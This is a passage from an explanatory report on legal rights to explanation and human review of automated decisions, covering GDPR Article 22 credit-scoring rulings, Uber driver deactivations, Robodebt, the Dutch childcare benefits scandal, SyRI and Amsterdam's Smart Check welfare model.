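| Article 22(1) | freedom from significant decisions based solely on automated processing | a refusal by software alone is lawful only under an exception |
| Article 22(3) | human intervention, a chance to state her view and a right to contest | someone at the bank has to consider her objection |

Article 22(1) has three exceptions. Software may decide alone if this is necessary for a contract, if the person has explicitly consented, or if a law authorises it and provides its own safeguards. The rights in Article 22(3) apply to decisions made under the contract and consent exceptions.

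Article 15 of the GDPR entitles this applicant to a copy of her recorded values whether or not she also has a right to an explanation. But if the fault lay in the bank's formula, her file would look correct, and to find the fault she would need to know how the bank had used her data. The GDPR was unclear about whether she had a right to know this. Only recital 71, part of the regulation's preamble, mentions a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached", and recitals help courts interpret a regulation but don't create rights on their own.

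### Whether the GDPR contains a right to explanation

In 2016 the Oxford researchers Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote, in *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"*, that the GDPR would effectively let people ask for an explanation of a decision an algorithm had made about them. Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, two of the inventors of counterfactual explanations, replied with Luciano Floridi in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017). They argued that the GDPR's binding text promises only a general account of how a system works, for these reasons:

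- The European Parliament had proposed a binding right to an explanation, but the final version mentions it only in the recital.
- Organisations must provide the information in Articles 13 and 14 when they obtain someone's data, usually before they have decided anything, so it can't concern a particular decision.
- Article 15 uses the same words, including "envisaged consequences", which refers to the future. It should therefore mean the same thing, even for someone who asks after a decision.

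They thought this was a weakness in the law and suggested ways to repair it.

Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles disagreed in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017), arguing that the information has to be meaningful to the person who receives it, who is usually not an expert and may want to contest the decision. They also doubted that explaining a system in general could be separated from explaining one of its decisions. For example, someone with the bank's formula and her own file can work out why she scored 510. But for a model with 652 features, a general description simple enough for an ordinary person to read would leave most individual results unexplained.

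In *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale doubted that a right to explanation would achieve much even if it existed. They pointed out that Article 22 covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, and that such a right leaves each individual to challenge a system themselves. They expected more from other parts of the GDPR, such as the duty to assess a risky system before using it.

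The modernised Convention 108, a Council of Europe treaty, is more generous on paper. It lets people learn the reasoning behind data processing when the results are applied to them, even if a human took part in the decision.

*The Right to Explanation* (2025) still read Articles 13 to 15 of the GDPR mainly as rights to information, without a substantive right to a detailed explanation. By then the Court of Justice of the European Union, which has the final say on what EU law means, had decided two cases about credit scores.

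### SCHUFA and when a score is a decision

A German bank refused a loan to a woman, named in the case as OQ, after the credit bureau SCHUFA supplied her score. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the individual items in the calculation and their weights, calling them trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information to its customers, and that they made the decisions.

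If SCHUFA was right, nobody owed OQ an explanation of the score, because SCHUFA had not made the decision and the bank, which had, didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

In December 2023 the Court of Justice closed this gap. According to the summary of the ruling in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026), calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it when agreeing, carrying out or ending a contract. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost every case. The Court of Justice also read Article 22(1) as a prohibition that applies even if the person affected never invokes it.

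The court did not define how strongly a lender has to rely on a score for the score itself to count as a decision. Suppose one bank refuses everyone who scores below 540, while another asks an employee to weigh the score against an applicant's savings and job. The same score could be a decision at the first bank and only evidence at the second. The credit bureau's duties therefore depend on how its customers use the score, which it may not know.

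### CK's case against Dun & Bradstreet

In the second case, an Austrian phone company refused a €10-a-month mobile contract to a customer, identified as CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her as not creditworthy. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) describes what happened when she asked why.

The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic behind its assessment. The agency went to court, arguing that trade secrecy excused it from saying more. In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled against it. The agency had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", which did not let her understand how it arrived at her score.

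This ruling was final, but CK still got no explanation. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, refused to act because it thought the agency had met its obligation. The agency had told CK nothing new since the ruling. CK then sued the city in the Vienna Administrative Court.

That court also suspected that the information she had received was false. It included a score that showed very good credit standing, yet the phone company had received an assessment that made her look unable to pay €10 a month. An expert appointed by the court recommended that the agency disclose:

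- the personal data it had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
- the value it had assigned to her for each factor
- the ranges within which different data received the same value
- a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether the rest was true

The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice whether the GDPR required this much.

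#### What the agency had to explain

The Court of Justice first examined the word "meaningful", which is expressed differently in the official language versions. The Dutch and Portuguese versions use a word for "useful", the Romanian "relevant", and the Spanish and Polish "important". The German and English words can refer to how understandable the information is as well as how valuable it is. The court held that these meanings complement one another, so an organisation can't choose the least demanding one.

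The court relied mainly on the purpose of Article 15(1)(h), which is to help people use their rights under Article 22(3) to state their view on an automated decision and contest it. They can't use those rights properly without understanding the reasons for the decision, so the court held that Article 15(1)(h) gives them "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the decision-making mechanism and its result. For decisions within Article 22, this largely settles the dispute in favour of Selbst and Powles, whose argument also started from what people need to contest a decision.

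The explanation must describe in concise and plain language "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, so that she can understand which of her data the agency used. The agency must explain its system even if it is complicated.

Neither a mathematical formula alone nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and easy to understand. The court suggested that the Vienna judges might accept a statement of how far different personal data would have changed the result. Such a statement is close to a counterfactual explanation.

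The Houston judge in 2017 asked whether teachers could recalculate their scores, whereas the Court of Justice asked whether CK could understand hers. CK might be able to reproduce her score from a formula without understanding why it was low, or understand the reasons given in a clear letter without being able to verify them. When the Vienna court asked whether people must be able to check that an explanation is true, the Court of Justice answered only that the explanation must describe what the agency actually did.

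CK could check some of it in other ways. Her right to a copy of her data covered the facts the agency had used and the credit profile it had sent to the phone company. If that profile differed from the favourable score she had received, the agency also had to explain the difference.

#### How trade secrets are handled

An organisation that regards part of the explanation as a trade secret, or that would have to reveal other people's data, must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. Member states may not decide the outcome of that weighing in advance, so Austria could not keep its rule that generally denied access whenever it would endanger a business secret.

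This lets somebody outside the company check the explanation given to CK against the formula, a safeguard that the Wisconsin courts did not give Eric Loomis. CK may still never see the formula herself. The arrangement differs from the protective orders that Wexler recommends for American criminal trials, under which the defendant's own expert could examine the code.

#### What Austrian and German authorities did next

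The Court of Justice only interprets EU law, so it left the Vienna court to decide what Dun & Bradstreet had to tell CK. The ruling soon affected other credit agencies. Within two weeks the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), Austria's data protection authority, had written to the trade association for financial services about the ruling and credit scoring. PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* describes a case in which a credit agency denied making automated decisions. An Austrian court rejected this because other companies relied substantially on the agency's scores, and required the agency to explain the procedure it had applied.

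A decision published by the privacy group noyb (2025) found that a company had broken Article 22(1) by automatically calculating a "RiskIndicator" about a man and passing it on. The company had also failed to tell him about the automated decision or give him the information he had asked for.

In April 2025 LG Bayreuth (2025), a regional court in Germany, required a credit agency to explain which data had affected a score, how, and with what weight. The court held that a general description of the method was not enough and that trade secrecy did not excuse the agency. It also accepted that someone could claim damages for feeling powerless against an opaque system. This is only one regional court's view, though it is compatible with the ruling from Luxembourg, which says that a formula alone is not enough of an explanation but does not say that weights must stay secret.

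These rights can take a long time to enforce. In another Austrian dispute, a mail-order company looked up a customer's credit score in April 2019, and in 2026 the Supreme Administrative Court was still dealing with the agency's duty to explain (gesetzefinden.at, 2026). In CK's case, more than five years passed between a final judgment in her favour and a ruling on what that judgment meant.

### Whether technical explanations inform anyone

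Górski argues that technical explanations often produce a "regulatory fiction", in which a company formally complies with a duty of transparency but the consumer learns nothing she can use. For example, a bank might tell an applicant that being 55 contributed 40 per cent towards its refusal. Even if that figure is accurate, she still doesn't know whether the bank was entitled to consider her age or how she could respond.

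Górski compares a bank with a judge. People expect a judge to give written reasons that connect the facts with the law, not an account of which neurons fired during the decision. A judge who relies on an expert witness must also do more than report that the expert gave an opinion. By the same standard, a bank that relies on a credit score should set out the facts, the legal and contractual rules, and the argument that leads from them to a refusal.

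Like the justifications that Diakopoulos distinguishes from explanations, this would help the applicant contest a rule as well as a fact. But a bank could write a persuasive justification that has little to do with why its software refused her. Judges can also give reasons that hide their motives, though a higher court can examine whether those reasons support the result. The Court of Justice's demand for the procedure "actually applied" guards against invented reasons. A justification is therefore useful only alongside a faithful explanation, and Górski's broad reading of the right includes both.

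His case rests mainly on legal argument and on experience of building such systems, but some research supports it. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), legal experts and practitioners assessed explanations produced by current methods and found them hard to understand and lacking in information. People without legal training would probably struggle at least as much.

In *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained*, Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024) derived requirements for explanation methods from several areas of European and German law, including data protection, product liability and the duties of company directors. Each area required different qualities, and existing methods did not fully provide them. The main gaps were in faithfulness and in estimates of how far to trust an explanation.

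Better methods could close those gaps, but they wouldn't answer Górski's objection that even perfectly accurate weights would leave a consumer without usable reasons. *An Uninterpretable Right* is more pessimistic and calls explanation rights reassuring but misleading, because legal and machine reasoning are too different. That claim seems too strong for simple systems. The bank's formula contains reasons any applicant could follow, and the false late payment is a factual error she could dispute.

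*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes the more modest remedy of attaching a card to each explanation. The card would describe in plain language what the explanation shows about the decision and what its limits are. For instance, an applicant's card could include a warning that a SHAP value doesn't show what would happen if her income rose.

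### Uber's deactivated drivers

Uber's software matches drivers with passengers, and drivers can't earn anything through the app if Uber deactivates their accounts. Two sets of proceedings in the Netherlands, where Uber has its European headquarters, have examined how far humans were involved in decisions to deactivate drivers.

#### The 2023 appeal rulings

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in several cases that drivers had brought against Uber and its competitor Ola. Some of the drivers, from Britain and Portugal, had lost their Uber accounts after the company accused them of fraud. Uber said a specialist team had reviewed the evidence and made the decisions, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021.

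The appeal court found that, for some of the drivers, human involvement in the decision was little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown what qualifications and knowledge its reviewers had. Article 22 therefore applied even though employees had handled the cases, and those drivers were entitled to an explanation. The court also rejected Uber's trade secrecy argument.

Górski reports that the court asked only for the general weights that apply to all drivers, not for how the factors affected the individual decision. This approach is hard to defend after the 2025 judgment in CK's case, which requires an explanation of the result for the person concerned.

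#### The fine of August 2026

The second proceedings began in France in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, complained to the French data protection authority on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. The Dutch authority led the investigation under the GDPR's rules for cross-border cases. It had already fined Uber €10 million for failing to inform drivers properly and €290 million for transferring their data outside the EU, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026).

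In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for decisions made between 2018 and 2022. According to the authority, Uber's software suspended drivers without human involvement for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and deactivated them permanently if the low ratings continued. The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about these automated decisions. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* adds that Uber has since stopped the violations and has appealed, so no court has yet given a final judgment.

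Uber calls the fine disproportionate. The company says in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* (Sterling, Reuters) that its policies include human review and let drivers dispute a suspension. It says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never automated permanent deactivations. Uber also says that few people were affected, since it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

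Those 126 drivers were deactivated in a single year for a single reason, and they don't include anyone the software suspended for suspected fraud. Dividing the fine by 126, which gives about €6.5 million each, therefore overstates the amount per driver affected. The fine also reflects Uber's size. Rijo (2026) calculates in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* that it is about 1.85 per cent of the company's worldwide turnover in 2025. The GDPR allows up to 4 per cent.

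The two sides disagree about the facts of the permanent deactivations. For temporary suspensions, they also disagree about the law, including whether briefly losing access to the app affects a driver as significantly as Article 22 requires. Someone who depends on this income would notice even a few days without it, but an hour-long suspension would be a harder case.

The Dutch authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, also said that a human should have looked at these decisions first. Article 22(3) requires a chance to complain afterwards as one of the safeguards when automation is allowed, but providing that chance doesn't make automation lawful. Uber would still need to meet one of the three exceptions, for example by showing that automatic suspension was necessary for its contracts with drivers.

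Drivers receive nothing from the fine. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped the French drivers seek their data, told Reuters it was preparing a collective claim for compensation.

### What makes human review real

The legal effect of human involvement depends on when it occurs. If a person really makes the decision, Article 22 does not apply, and the organisation also avoids the clearest duty to explain the logic behind it. If software makes the decision alone, Article 22(3) may entitle the person affected to human review afterwards. A company therefore has a reason to involve an employee before the decision is made and to overstate that employee's role.

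European data protection authorities anticipated this in guidelines they adopted in 2017, under which a token gesture does not count as human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and has to consider all the relevant data. In 2023, Uber could not prove that its reviewers had the necessary competence. Even a qualified reviewer with full authority may simply agree with the software, as volunteers readily did in the apartment and beer-review experiments described earlier.

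Professionals can also rely too much on automated suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
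|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | **20%** |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | **25%** |
| Very experienced | 82% | **46%** |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced readers were wrong more often than right after a bad suggestion. All the readers could see the scan and were trained to interpret it, which is more than many reviewers of credit or welfare decisions have.

Records from a Polish system also suggest that people defer to software. From 2014, software in Polish job centres sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result but did so in only 0.58 per cent of cases. Researchers attributed this to lack of time and fear of repercussions from supervisors, among other causes. The low rate doesn't prove that clerks were deferring, because they would also make few changes if the software were nearly always right.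 Distinguishing between these explanations requires knowing how many of the unchanged decisions were wrong.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault had made software display the wrong risk scores for some families. The staff didn't know about the fault, yet they were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from a recommendation. They had other information about each family, including what the caller had told them, so they could notice when a score did not fit.

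People may defer to any confident adviser, human or machine. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), ran three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm's advice than the same advice from a human expert. Replacing the score with a colleague's recommendation would therefore not make a second reviewer more independent.

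These studies suggest that reviewers' access to independent information matters at least as much as their formal authority. A bank employee who sees only the woman's file and her score of 510 has good reason to confirm the refusal, because the file shows two late payments. An employee who also sees her bank statements, or asks her about the payments, can discover that one belongs to someone else. Reviewers also need enough time and supervisors who accept that some decisions will change.

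An organisation could test its review process as the radiology researchers did, by slipping cases with known errors into the reviewers' work and counting how many they catch. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. He wants public agencies to produce evidence that their form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't require this. In *Another View on Article 22 GDPR* (2026), Mike concludes that explanations are legally necessary but insufficient without genuine human oversight and a real chance to challenge the result.

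### What now applies in the EU and Britain

Newer laws extend the right to explanation to decisions in which people take part, at least on paper.

| Law | Decisions it covers | What the person can obtain | Starting date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | significant decisions based solely on automated processing | an explanation and, in most cases, human intervention and a right to contest | May 2018 |
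| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | credit assessments that involve automated processing | an explanation, a chance to respond and a review of the decision | 20 November 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | significant decisions based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems | an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | originally 2 August 2026, but see below |
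| British data protection law | significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | information, human intervention and a right to contest | February 2026 |

#### Consumer credit

The new Consumer Credit Directive is the most useful of these laws for the woman in the loan example. It applies whenever automated processing of personal data is part of the assessment, so a bank can't avoid it by having an employee approve the software's result. She can ask for a clear explanation, including how the processing affected the decision, and then ask for a person to review both the assessment and the refusal. The bank must also assess her on relevant and accurate information.

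Górski warns that the directive leaves the required "logic" almost as vague as the GDPR does. It could mean a statement that the bank used AI, a set of formulas, or anything in between. The judgment in CK's case should help clarify this, because the two laws have similar wording. But the directive excludes most loans secured on homes, and probably phone contracts like CK's, where the customer pays for a service while receiving it.

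#### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 applies to AI systems that the AI Act lists as high-risk, including many used in hiring, education and access to public services. People can ask an organisation to explain a decision based on such a system's output if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The software need not have made the decision alone, so a job applicant could ask how a ranking influenced the recruiter who rejected him. Article 86 does not give him a right to have the rejection reconsidered.

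It also applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. Górski concludes that it won't apply to credit scoring, which the Consumer Credit Directive covers.

The starting date of Article 86 has become uncertain. A manual by Austria's Sozialministerium (2025) gave the date as 2 August 2026. In July 2026 an amendment to the Act postponed the duties for listed high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so it arguably started on time. But it depends on the category of high-risk systems, and an organisation could reply that no system legally belongs to that category until the postponed rules apply. Until a court decides, people who ask for an explanation before December 2027 will be safer relying on the GDPR where they can.

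#### Proposals to change Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22. The current text gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, with three exceptions. The proposed text would instead list the same three as grounds on which organisations may make such decisions. It would also clarify that automation can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made the decision.

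That clarification matters more than the change of form. Under the present text, people can object to a lender's use of the contract exception by arguing that an employee could have read the application, so automation was only convenient. The proposal would remove this objection. People would keep the right to human intervention and to contest the result, so the quality of the review after the decision would matter even more.

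#### Britain

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since loosened its version. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, organisations can let software make most significant decisions without relying on one of the three exceptions. Strict limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnic origin. For other significant decisions by software, the organisation must tell people about the decision, let them respond and contest the result, and provide human intervention on request.

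The British law defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", a test that EU law leaves to guidelines and courts. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. British data protection law would now allow a company like Uber to let software suspend a driver first and offer him a human review afterwards.

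## Welfare fraud systems in the Netherlands and Australia

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used its Robodebt scheme to demand money from hundreds of thousands of people without lawful proof that they owed it, even though the scheme's calculation was simple enough to do on a phone. COMPAS and the Austrian credit score, by contrast, were hard to contest because the companies behind them kept their methods secret.

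### Income averaging in Robodebt

Australia pays many benefits fortnightly, and the amount depends on what the person earned that fortnight. Under Robodebt, the Department of Human Services compared the earnings people had reported with the totals their employers had given the tax office. According to passages of the inquiry report reprinted by Self-Employed Australia, when the two didn't match, the department told the recipient to explain the difference online. If she didn't respond, or agreed with the employer's total, the department spread that total evenly over a period, often the dates of employment the employer had given. If the averaged income was too high for the benefit she had received, the department claimed the excess benefit as a debt.

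Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the tax year and claims no benefits. She then leaves her job to study and receives a benefit of A$500 a fortnight for the second half. Under a simplified income test, she can earn A$100 a fortnight without losing any benefit, and each dollar above that reduces her benefit by 50 cents. Her employer has reported the whole tax year as her period of employment.

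| Per fortnight | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Benefit received | A$0 | A$500 |
| Earnings after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit allowed on averaged earnings | none claimed | A$50 |
| Apparent overpayment | A$0 | **A$450** |

Over 13 fortnights the apparent overpayment comes to A$5,850, though the student was entitled to every dollar she received. Her employer's total and her own reports are correct, but the rule that combines them is wrong, so she can't point to a false entry in her file as the woman in the loan example could.

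Income averaging doesn't harm people who earn the same amount every fortnight. In The Conversation's *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, Peter Whiteford, who wrote a report for the official inquiry, explains that few people without standard full-time hours are likely to have such stable earnings. Students are especially at risk because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

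### Why winning an appeal changed so little

An agency that claims a debt normally has to prove it, but under Robodebt the recipient had to disprove it. For the student, that would mean finding payslips, perhaps from several years earlier, to show when she had earned the money.

Terry Carney, who worked at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal for almost 40 years, repeatedly ruled that robodebt's method of raising debts was unlawful. According to The New Daily's *Flawed assumptions underpinned robodebt* (2023), Carney held that recipients did not have to supply payslips to avoid a debt, and that averaging their income was not strong enough evidence of one. The department never appealed against such a ruling, though Carney said it usually appealed quickly when a major policy was at stake.

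The department kept the rulings out of public view by not appealing them. An appeal would have gone to the tribunal's second tier, where the cases would have become public, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*. The department accepted each result for the person involved but rejected the reasoning and went on averaging everyone else's income. The official who ran its internal reviews admitted that she had never read a significant 2017 ruling against the scheme, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023).

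Landau and colleagues recommend that agencies track the number and nature of challenges, because many challenges may indicate a flaw in the system. In Australia, a tribunal had told the department what the flaw was, which was more useful than a statistical warning, but the department had no duty to apply a ruling about one recipient to the others.

The courts took longer. Madeleine Masterton sued in early 2019, but the department cancelled her debt before a judge could rule on it. In November 2019, the Federal Court declared Deanna Amato's debt invalid after the government conceded that it was. The government then stopped raising debts based on averaging alone. In 2020 it reduced every debt based wholly or partly on averaging to zero, and Prime Minister Scott Morrison apologised, as APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) recounts.

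A letter showing the student's averaged earnings next to her actual earnings would have let her see the mistake immediately. She would still have needed the payslips to challenge it, and a successful challenge would not have helped other students with the same problem.

### The Royal Commission and the settlements

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, an independent public inquiry, reported in July 2023. It called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" (quoted in barnoldlaw, 2023, *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*). It heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. It also criticised two bodies meant to supervise the government, the Commonwealth Ombudsman and the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner.

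Estimates of the number of people affected by Robodebt range from more than 400,000 to more than 500,000. The welfare organisation ACOSS uses the lower figure in Open Forum's *Key Robodebt RC recommendations still not implemented two years on*, and Prime Minister Albanese gives the higher one in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The judge who approved the first class action settlement in 2021 found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion. Under that settlement, the government repaid A$751 million and added A$112 million in interest, according to a timeline by The Conversation.

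The claimants' lawyers appealed against that settlement in 2024, after the Royal Commission uncovered new evidence. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* reports that on 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved another A$475 million in compensation, plus up to A$73.5 million for legal and administrative costs. The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports about 125,000 registered claimants, so the average is A$3,800 before any share for the company that funded the lawsuit. Claimants who chose a fixed payment should receive it between October 2026 and March 2027. Those who asked for an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028, more than eight years after the scheme ended.

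Several of the Royal Commission's recommendations address the ignored rulings. They would require a system for bringing important tribunal decisions to a department's attention, and another for publishing them. The government accepted all the recommendations fully or in principle, according to its *Government response*. A new tribunal replaced the old one in October 2024, but ACOSS complained in 2025 that some recommendations were still not in force.

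In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) reported on six people referred by the Royal Commission. In *NACC’s report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026), the member of parliament Kate Chaney responded that Australia still needed a law on automated government decisions, with compulsory transparency, safeguards and oversight. She also called for the release of a sealed chapter of the Royal Commission's report.

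### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax administration pays working parents an advance towards the cost of childcare and checks later whether they were entitled to it. In 2013 it began scoring applications for risk with a model trained on past cases, and employees examined those with the highest scores. For several years, one of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority concluded in 2020 that this was unlawful and discriminatory.

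The model selected people to examine but did not calculate the debts. Many parents instead came under suspicion because a fraud team was investigating the agency that arranged their childcare.

The debts were large because of how the administration interpreted the law. Parents had to pay part of the childcare cost themselves, and if they couldn't prove they had paid their full share, the administration could reclaim the whole year's benefit. Suppose childcare cost €12,000, the benefit covered €10,000, and a mother could prove she had paid only €1,500 of her €2,000 share. Under this all-or-nothing rule she owed the full €10,000, whereas under a proportional rule she would have owed about €417, the benefit on the missing €500 of costs.

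For years, appeals against this rule failed because the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, agreed that the law required full repayment. In October 2019 it reversed its position and held that the administration could reclaim a proportionate amount. Until then, a parent who could not prove a single payment could lose her appeal even if she understood the decision and proved everything else.

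Many parents couldn't establish the facts of their cases because the administration did not always give them or the courts the complete file. Some who asked for their files received pages that officials had almost entirely blacked out. Parents couldn't supply a document if they didn't know the administration considered it missing.

The authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud over six years, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In December 2020, a parliamentary inquiry published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, which blamed parliament and the administrative courts as well as the tax administration. The government resigned the following month.

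An explanation of the risk score could have exposed the use of nationality years earlier, which would have been important, but it would not have reduced anyone's debt from €10,000 to €417.

### The SyRI judgment

In February 2020 a Dutch court stopped a different fraud-detection system, SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie), largely because outsiders could not check it. SyRI combined records from bodies such as the tax administration, benefit agencies and local councils. The law allowed it to use 17 categories of data, including work, tax, property and housing. A "risk report" marked someone as worth investigating for fraud.

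The judgment, The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), outlines the method as the government described it:

1. Officials chose risk indicators, such as a bank balance that had grown very quickly or several people claiming benefits that didn't fit their shared address.
2. Each indicator carried points, with more for the less likely ones.
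3. Anyone whose total reached a cut-off became a possible hit, which an analyst then checked for obvious mistakes.

The government called this a "simple decision tree". A coalition of civil society groups, two writers and a trade union argued that it was closer to mass surveillance with self-learning software. The court couldn't tell who was right, because the government refused to reveal the indicators or the model, even to the judges. It feared that people who knew the indicators would adjust their behaviour.

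The government also had no duty to tell people that it had used their data in SyRI or filed a risk report on them, though it announced each project in its official gazette. A report could stay in a register for two years, and people could learn of it only by asking. The court found it hard to see how anyone could defend themselves in those circumstances.

The government had used SyRI only in what it called problem districts. The court saw a risk that the system would link fraud with low income or an immigrant background, and it could not assess whether the safeguards were enough. It did not find that SyRI had discriminated against anyone or that any report was wrong.

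The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a good enough reason to interfere with privacy. But they found the law behind SyRI "insufficiently transparent and verifiable", so it violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. They also objected that no independent body reviewed beforehand whether a project needed all the data it combined. The court left open whether a risk report counted as an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR.

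The Wisconsin judges in *Loomis* couldn't find out how COMPAS worked either, but they let courts go on using it, with warnings. The outcomes differed partly because Loomis was trying to overturn his own sentence, while the Dutch groups challenged the law itself and didn't have to prove an error in anyone's case. The Dutch ruling leaves room for some secrecy, since the court said other legal safeguards might make up for a lack of insight into the model.

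### What specialists think explanation and contestation require

Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 European specialists in AI regulation for *Two Means to an End Goal*. Some of the specialists had helped to prepare the EU's AI Act. They sorted 40 cards describing ways to explain or contest a decision, and discussed a model that the French family benefits agency uses to predict fraud. The model covers 13 million households and flags about 100,000 a year for detailed investigation. The researchers withheld the participants' occupations to protect their anonymity, so the study can't show whether lawyers and technologists disagree.

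The participants distinguished descriptive explanations of how the system works from normative explanations, which give the reasons for the decision and for using the system at all. The normative kind is much like the justifications Diakopoulos describes. Most participants thought people need an explanation before they can contest anything because, as one put it, "contesting presupposes understanding".

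They had a clearer idea of explanation than of contestation. They often put the cards about explanation in a single group but spread the other cards over several, such as appeals, correction of data, court remedies and audits. Many knew the court remedies well but had barely heard of alternatives such as mediation or tools for public scrutiny. Some worried that an agency that made complaints easy would receive more than it could handle. One thought people had a duty not to contest a decision merely to delay it.

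The distinction helps show how the three systems failed differently. SyRI mainly lacked a descriptive explanation, and the court said so. A descriptive explanation of Robodebt would have taken one sentence, saying that the system divided a year's income into equal parts. A normative explanation would have required the department to name the law that allowed this, and no such law existed. Dutch parents could get a normative explanation, which was that the law required full repayment. Reasons protect people only if someone with power over the agency is willing to reject bad ones, and for years the highest court accepted this one.

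In discussing the French model, several participants similarly thought that individual explanations and appeals would achieve little if politicians had designed a system to impose penalties, or if it singled out vulnerable people. Asked how to advise a woman the model had flagged, one replied that "she doesn't stand a chance". Participants put more hope in collective action, such as class actions and campaigns by civil society groups, which can challenge a pattern of decisions. Their view is consistent with the outcomes of Robodebt, where collective action won compensation, and SyRI, where it ended the system. But the Robodebt class action came only after four years of wrongful debts, and the SyRI case took almost two years to reach judgment.

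### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

Amsterdam began designing a welfare model called Smart Check in 2019 and tried to avoid the faults of the earlier Dutch systems. Caseworkers were sending suspicious benefit applications to investigators, who could demand bank records or visit people's homes. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. The city wanted the model to flag fewer people and be right more often.

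Amsterdam chose an explainable boosting machine, an interpretable model that adds up a contribution from each feature, as the bank's formula does, but lets each contribution follow a curve instead of a straight line. Smart Check used 15 features, including assets, earlier benefits and the number of registered addresses, and left out sex, age and nationality. An application that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the national Algorithm Register, one employee then checked whether the application needed investigating, a second investigated it and a third made the decision.

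The Participation Council, which represents benefit recipients, opposed the plan from the start. After it objected, the city dropped some features, including age, but in March 2022 the council called for an end to the project. It argued that only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent, so scoring every applicant was disproportionate. A right of appeal might not have reassured its members, since in a study described in the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged*, such a right raised benefit recipients' trust in AI decisions only slightly.

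#### Testing for bias

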